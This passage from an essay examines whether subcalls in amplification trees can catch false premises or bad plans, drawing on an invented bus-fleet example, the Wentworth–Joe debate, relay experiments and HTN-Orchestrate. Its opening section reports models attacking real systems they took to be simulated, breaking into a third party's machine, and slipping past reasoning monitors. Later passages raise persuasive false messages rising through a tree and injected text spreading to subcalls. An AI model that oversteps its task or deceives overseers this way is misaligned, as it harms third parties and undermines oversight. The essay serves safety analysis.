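Anthropic later showed each result from the run, without context, to fresh instances of the same model. These instances judged 79 percent of the results to be likely signs of a real system, but Mythos 5 had clearly said so at only 1 percent of its steps. For the research model, the figures were 66 and 31 percent while it was testing whether the internet was real. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic asked the fresh instances directly, while Mythos 5 didn't address the question at 27 percent of its steps. But at 72 percent of its steps, it called the evidence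 simulated.

The fresh instances' lack of memory helped here because they had not read the false instruction and had no long run of earlier work that depended on it. A tree of subcalls can get the same benefit by sending the premise to a new subcall as a neutral question, such as "Were there any fires at the depot in 2021?"

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the internet was real. At one point, this raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it didn't significantly change what the model did. Adding a single line that said outright that the target was on the public internet had far more effect. With that line, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A subcall's answer may likewise have more effect if it says "There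 was no fire" rather than "I found little information about a fire".

It is unclear how much the false instruction misled Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. The simulation was also a convenient excuse for carrying on. Of the other two models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made much the same assumption about the systems it entered.

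A reviewer could also have missed the false premise. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Much like the root with its total for diesel, the monitors were reading text that already assumed the premise was true.

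Giving a model a way to stop made a large difference. The research model began looking elsewhere after its assigned target shut down. In replays, Anthropic told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When the replay began early, the model always ended the task within four turns of discovering the target was gone. When the replay began later, while the model was already considering whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40 percent of the time.

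The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to stop without any such prompting. It had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and used a command to abort the task, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. During the run, it tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a third party's machine.

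## Can a subcall notice that a clear question serves a bad plan?

A subcall that doubts the depot fire can look for a record of it, but "Which electric bus is cheapest per seat?" offers nothing similar to check. The question is clear, contains no false premise, and can be answered from manufacturers' prices and seat counts. The fault is in the plan behind it, which doesn't account for how few buses the depot can charge. A subcall that has only the question can't see that fault, just as the subagent that correctly dated a song couldn't see that the user had meant a novel.

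### Why the question gives no warning

Suppose 1,000 cities are planning to buy electric buses, and 100 of the plans are bad because the buses will have nowhere to charge. Planners in 30 percent of the cities ask a subcall which bus is cheapest per seat, and they ask equally often whether their plan is good or bad. The subcall therefore gets the question from 30 cities with bad plans and 270 with good ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the plan behind the question is bad is

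P(bad | question) = P(question | bad) × P(bad) / P(question) = 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.3 = 10%.

That is also the share of bad plans among all 1,000 cities, so the question gives the subcall no information about whether the plan is bad.

A subcall that sees only the question cannot tell good plans from bad ones, whatever policy it follows for replying. If it objects to 40 percent of the seat questions from bad plans, it will also object to 40 percent of those from good plans, because the messages are identical. Nine in ten of its objections will be wrong. A more intelligent subcall would do no better, though it might estimate more accurately how many plans are bad.

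The argument assumes that good and bad plans produce the question equally often. But a planner who has checked the grid may have narrowed the choice to a few models, and so be less likely to ask about seats. If only 20 percent of good plans produce the question, the subcall gets it from 180 of them, and the chance of a bad plan rises to 30/210, or about 14 percent. Real questions probably contain small clues like this, but a 14 percent chance of a bad plan is still a weak reason to object.

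A subcall could also add the warning "Check that you can charge them" to every answer. This would help 30 of the 300 cities, and fleets are expensive enough to justify taking a few seconds of the others' time. But plans can fail for many reasons. If 50 are worth mentioning and every subcall mentions them all, a parent with 16 subcalls gets 800 warnings, nearly all irrelevant.

### What one line of purpose adds

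Now suppose planners add a line about what the answer is for. The line reads "We want to run the whole fleet from one depot" for 80 percent of bad plans and 10 percent of good ones.

| What the subcall has | Bad plans that fit | Good plans that fit | Chance that the plan is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The question about seats | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| The question and the line about one depot | 24 | 27 | 47% |

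The line makes such a difference because it is eight times as common in bad plans as in good ones. "We want good value for money" would make no difference, because both kinds of planner would write it.

A 47 percent chance is a good reason to ask about charging, but not to reject the plan. Suppose a reply takes an hour and settles the matter nine times in ten. By the earlier rule for asking, the question is worthwhile if a bad plan would waste more than 2.4 hours of work. Without the line, the threshold would be about 11 hours. If the subcall can also look up the depot's grid connection, it can check whether its suspicion is right. The subcall still has to think of using the purpose it has been given, as with commander's intent.

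A list of the parent's other questions can be just as informative. Suppose 90 percent of good plans include a question about charging, but only 10 percent of bad ones do. A worker who finds no such question on the list can narrow the 1,000 plans to 90 bad ones and 90 good ones. A worker who sees only one subquestion can't notice that another is missing.

### Can a tree discover that it is asking the wrong questions?

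The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that a subcall can notice when a clear question serves a bad plan. In *The Plan*, a post about his research priorities, he dismissed HCH as an infinite bureaucracy that would fail for the same reasons real bureaucracies do. A commenter whom Wentworth addresses as Joe disagreed.

Joe argued that much of the friction in bureaucracies comes from people's different values and incentives, whereas copies of one person share all their unselfish aims. Wentworth replied that most bureaucrats already mean well. He thought they lacked good places to divide a problem, so that people can work on one part without knowing much about the rest. Joe thought this would make HCH inefficient rather than incapable, since it could spend more than 99 percent of its time making its answers robust.

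Wentworth thought it was a matter of capability. Someone who can't tell an expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell who could make that judgement for him either, so delegating the choice doesn't help. If the person at the top fails to convey what she wants, nobody below can correct this, because only she knows what she meant.

Joe's answer was to have the tree forward the top question unaltered to many teams instead of dividing it. The teams would try different approaches while other teams criticised and summarised their work. Workers would ask about ambiguity at every step and have pointers to their parent's context. In the invented city, each team would start from "Should we replace our diesel buses with electric ones?" If each of ten teams had an independent 30 percent chance of thinking about the grid, there would be a 97 percent chance that at least one did.

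The teams wouldn't be independent if every worker were a copy of Hugh, who may not know that a fleet of electric buses needs a bigger grid connection. Joe's proposal partly allows for this, because his H is a hand-picked team with carefully chosen tools and plenty of data.

Wentworth complained that whenever someone finds a problem with HCH, the reply is that the people in it can do something more to fix it. If HCH depends on a long list of such fixes, he wants to see the list beforehand. Asking subcalls to write it only moves the difficulty down a level, because something still has to make sure their list is complete. Joe replied that anyone who could write the whole list probably wouldn't need people in the tree. He was pretty confident that his team, with HCH's help, would find what it needed within a couple of weeks.

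Wentworth thought this was roughly the crux. If the questions in a scheme are wrong, people who don't know the right ones can't discover this by watching it work. Even the top-level question only stands in for what somebody wanted. Suppose the council asks about replacing the fleet because it is worried about fumes outside a school. A thousand teams could write excellent answers about electric buses without learning that the council would have been happy to send the diesel ones down another road. According to Wentworth, this happens all the time in software, where a boss can explain the whole problem and the staff still solve the wrong one.

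A team in Joe's scheme could ask the council, "Why do you want to replace the buses?" But then the council would settle the matter, which Wentworth says only the council can do. So Joe and Wentworth agree about who has the answer, but disagree about whether capable, careful people will reliably think to ask when they get no sign from outside the tree that they have missed something.

Wentworth's argument is stronger against the council's question than against the one about seats. The purpose of the seat question is available one level up, so a worker with a pointer to it could find the flaw without asking the council. Wentworth accepts that his argument also applies to a person thinking alone, who can't see what she has overlooked either. He objects that a tree may be worse than she is at noticing what it has overlooked, and that nobody could tell by watching it. Researchers could partly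 test this by giving trees old plans with flaws that the researchers know about but the workers don't. That would show how often workers find such flaws, but not how well they would do with flaws that nobody has yet recognised.

Joe was less sure about systems that people could actually train, because they couldn't afford such elaborate teams.

### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, Ought tested how well people could continue work that somebody else had started, an idea suggested by Buck Shlegeris. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteer programmers worked on Project Euler problems, which require both mathematical insight and a working program. Each programmer had ten minutes with the notes and code so far, then handed them to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

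One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays solved four of the 40 problems they started and took 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem started. Only 25 of the relays had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans didn't rigorously compare relays with people working alone, and they think players might improve with practice, so the result doesn't show how inefficient relays have to be.

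The longest relay had 41 players, and one faulty line of code survived to the end. Unlike subcalls in an amplification tree, these players could read the original problem. But to find the fault, they had to understand both the problem and the program, which was difficult in ten minutes even with all the context they needed.

One player recalled opening documents ten pages long with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. This player made the most progress when there was a self-contained job to do. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number was prime, and the player could write that without understanding the rest. A subtask like this is easy for a newcomer because it doesn't require understanding the whole problem, but without that understanding the newcomer can't tell whether the solution really needs the subtask.

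Explanations can also do harm. Goldhaber and Evans mention a study in which people passed on what they had learned about using a tool. Those who received a predecessor's theory of how the tool worked could do worse, perhaps because they experimented less. A subcall that reads its parent's reasoning may also accept the plan instead of looking for a better one.

### Do the failures of real organisations carry over?

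In a later post, Wentworth cited the relay trials as evidence that people are bad at splitting up problems. A participant had told him that players kept repeating each other's work until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth also described a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would write a much better one.

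A commenter who had worked on hardware said that the best solution to a chip problem on his projects was sometimes to recognise that the users' requirements weren't quite what the team had thought. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, but a specialist who received only the laser problem would have looked for a better laser.

Others doubted that such experience tells us much about HCH. Wei Dai pointed out that economic theories of why organisations are inefficient depend on people having different interests, and that organisations also have to economise on expensive human labour. Neither condition would hold for a tree of identical copies. Wentworth replied that he had seen many coordination problems at startups of about 20 people who seemed to share a goal and weren't competing for credit. The question about seats supports him on this point, since the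 official and the analyst both want a good bus service.

Before anyone played, Rohin Shah had predicted that relays would do badly and guessed that one hard problem would take more than 50 times as long by relay. He was more hopeful about AI, because developers can work out a sophisticated procedure once and give it to every copy of a model, whereas a company has to teach it to each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if so much depends on the procedure, it should be central to the proposals and researchers should make testing it on people a high priority. An easy rule to start with would be to always send the purpose with the question.

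Wentworth also described a danger in letting subcalls send back more than answers. A worker deep in the tree might ignore its task and return an urgent message for the person at the top, with an argument attached. Parents pass on whatever seems most convincing, so in a huge tree the messages that reach the top could be extremely persuasive without being true. A sound objection to the plan would have to pass through the same parents and compete with those messages.

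He thinks dividing work can succeed, as it does in production lines and competitive markets. But an alignment scheme based on splitting problems would have to split nearly all of them well, including the subproblems, and he thinks a single problem that people can't divide could ruin the result.

### Sending the original task down the tree

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang et al., 2026) describes a current system that gives much of its tree the kind of context Joe wanted. A planner divides a task into subtasks, up to four at a time and no more than two levels deep. Each subtask that needs no further division goes to its own orchestrator, which receives the original task, its own objective, descriptions of the relevant tasks above it, and summaries of the results it depends on. The orchestrator then sends self-contained assignments, including the original constraints, to up to three workers at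 a time.

In the invented city, the orchestrator comparing buses would have the council's question and perhaps a description such as "choose 200 buses for the depot". That is enough information to raise doubts about charging. But the orchestrator can only send out workers, wait or finish, and when it finishes it marks the subtask as resolved or unresolved. The planner can rebuild the tree if work fails or the findings suggest that the current plan won't produce a solution. A correct cost per seat would be marked as resolved, and that status alone would give the planner no reason to reconsider. The orchestrator would have to raise any doubts in its summary, and the planner might not act on them.

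The planner's timing may do more to prevent pointless questions, because it waits to divide a subtask until it has the results that subtask depends on. In one case, the system had to find which author of a 1993 role-playing supplement later wrote a children's book. It first found the supplement's four authors, then wrote a subtask to check those four names. A version that planned everything in advance searched separately for suitable children's authors and then had to reconcile two lists. Similarly, a planner that had already learned that the depot can charge 20 buses would probably never ask about the cost per seat, but it would have to think of charging first.

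Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system correctly answered 89.7 percent of 1,266 difficult web research questions, compared with 87.3 percent for a main agent with parallel subagents and 73.9 percent for a single agent. Deng and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time and tested each version on the same 200 questions.

| Version | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 184 |
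| Tree planned before any work begins | 181 |
| One worker for each subtask | 179 |
| No rebuilding | 179 |

These differences are small enough to be luck. More importantly, every version included the original task and the descriptions of the tasks higher in the tree, so the experiment doesn't show whether this context improved the answers or led any subcall to question its subtask. To find out, researchers would have to run the same tree with and without this context on plans with a known flaw.

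### What the extra context gives away

Christiano wanted subquestions to reveal little about their parent questions, partly for security. Sending the original question to every subcall gives up that protection. If the council's question came with a paragraph that makes a model stop cooperating, all 4,368 subcalls in the three-level tree would receive it.

Context can spread honest mistakes too. If a parent's notes mention the depot fire, a subcall that reads them may be less likely to question it, as may have happened with Claude Mythos 5 and its false instruction. A subcall needs to know the plan to see that a question is pointless, but it may be better at checking facts without knowing the plan.

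A subcall can be given part of its parent's context. With 16 subquestions to a parent, Christiano's rule allows each possible parent to account for at most 1/32 of the total probability. In the example of the 1,000 cities, the bare question about seats could have come from any of 300 equally likely plans. Adding the line about one depot reduces these to 51, which is still within the limit, and raises the chance of a bad plan from 10 to 47 percent. Adding a copy of the parent's own question would leave only one possible parent and break the rule.

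So a one-line statement of purpose can be specific enough to prompt a useful question and still general enough to hide the parent. It can't hide everything, because any clue that a plan is bad also reveals something about the parent. If parents could write anything, the line could contain an attack, so developers might make them choose from a short menu of standard purposes.

Another option is to give the full context to one reviewer per parent and keep the subcalls isolated. The reviewer would read the council's question, the parent's plan and all 16 subquestions, and could notice that none of the subquestions is about charging. In the three-level tree, 273 reviewers would receive the full context, one-sixteenth the number of subcalls. The subcalls could still check facts without the parent's assumptions. But a reviewer that runs on the same model as the parent may lack the same knowledge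 of grid connections and approve all 16 subquestions.
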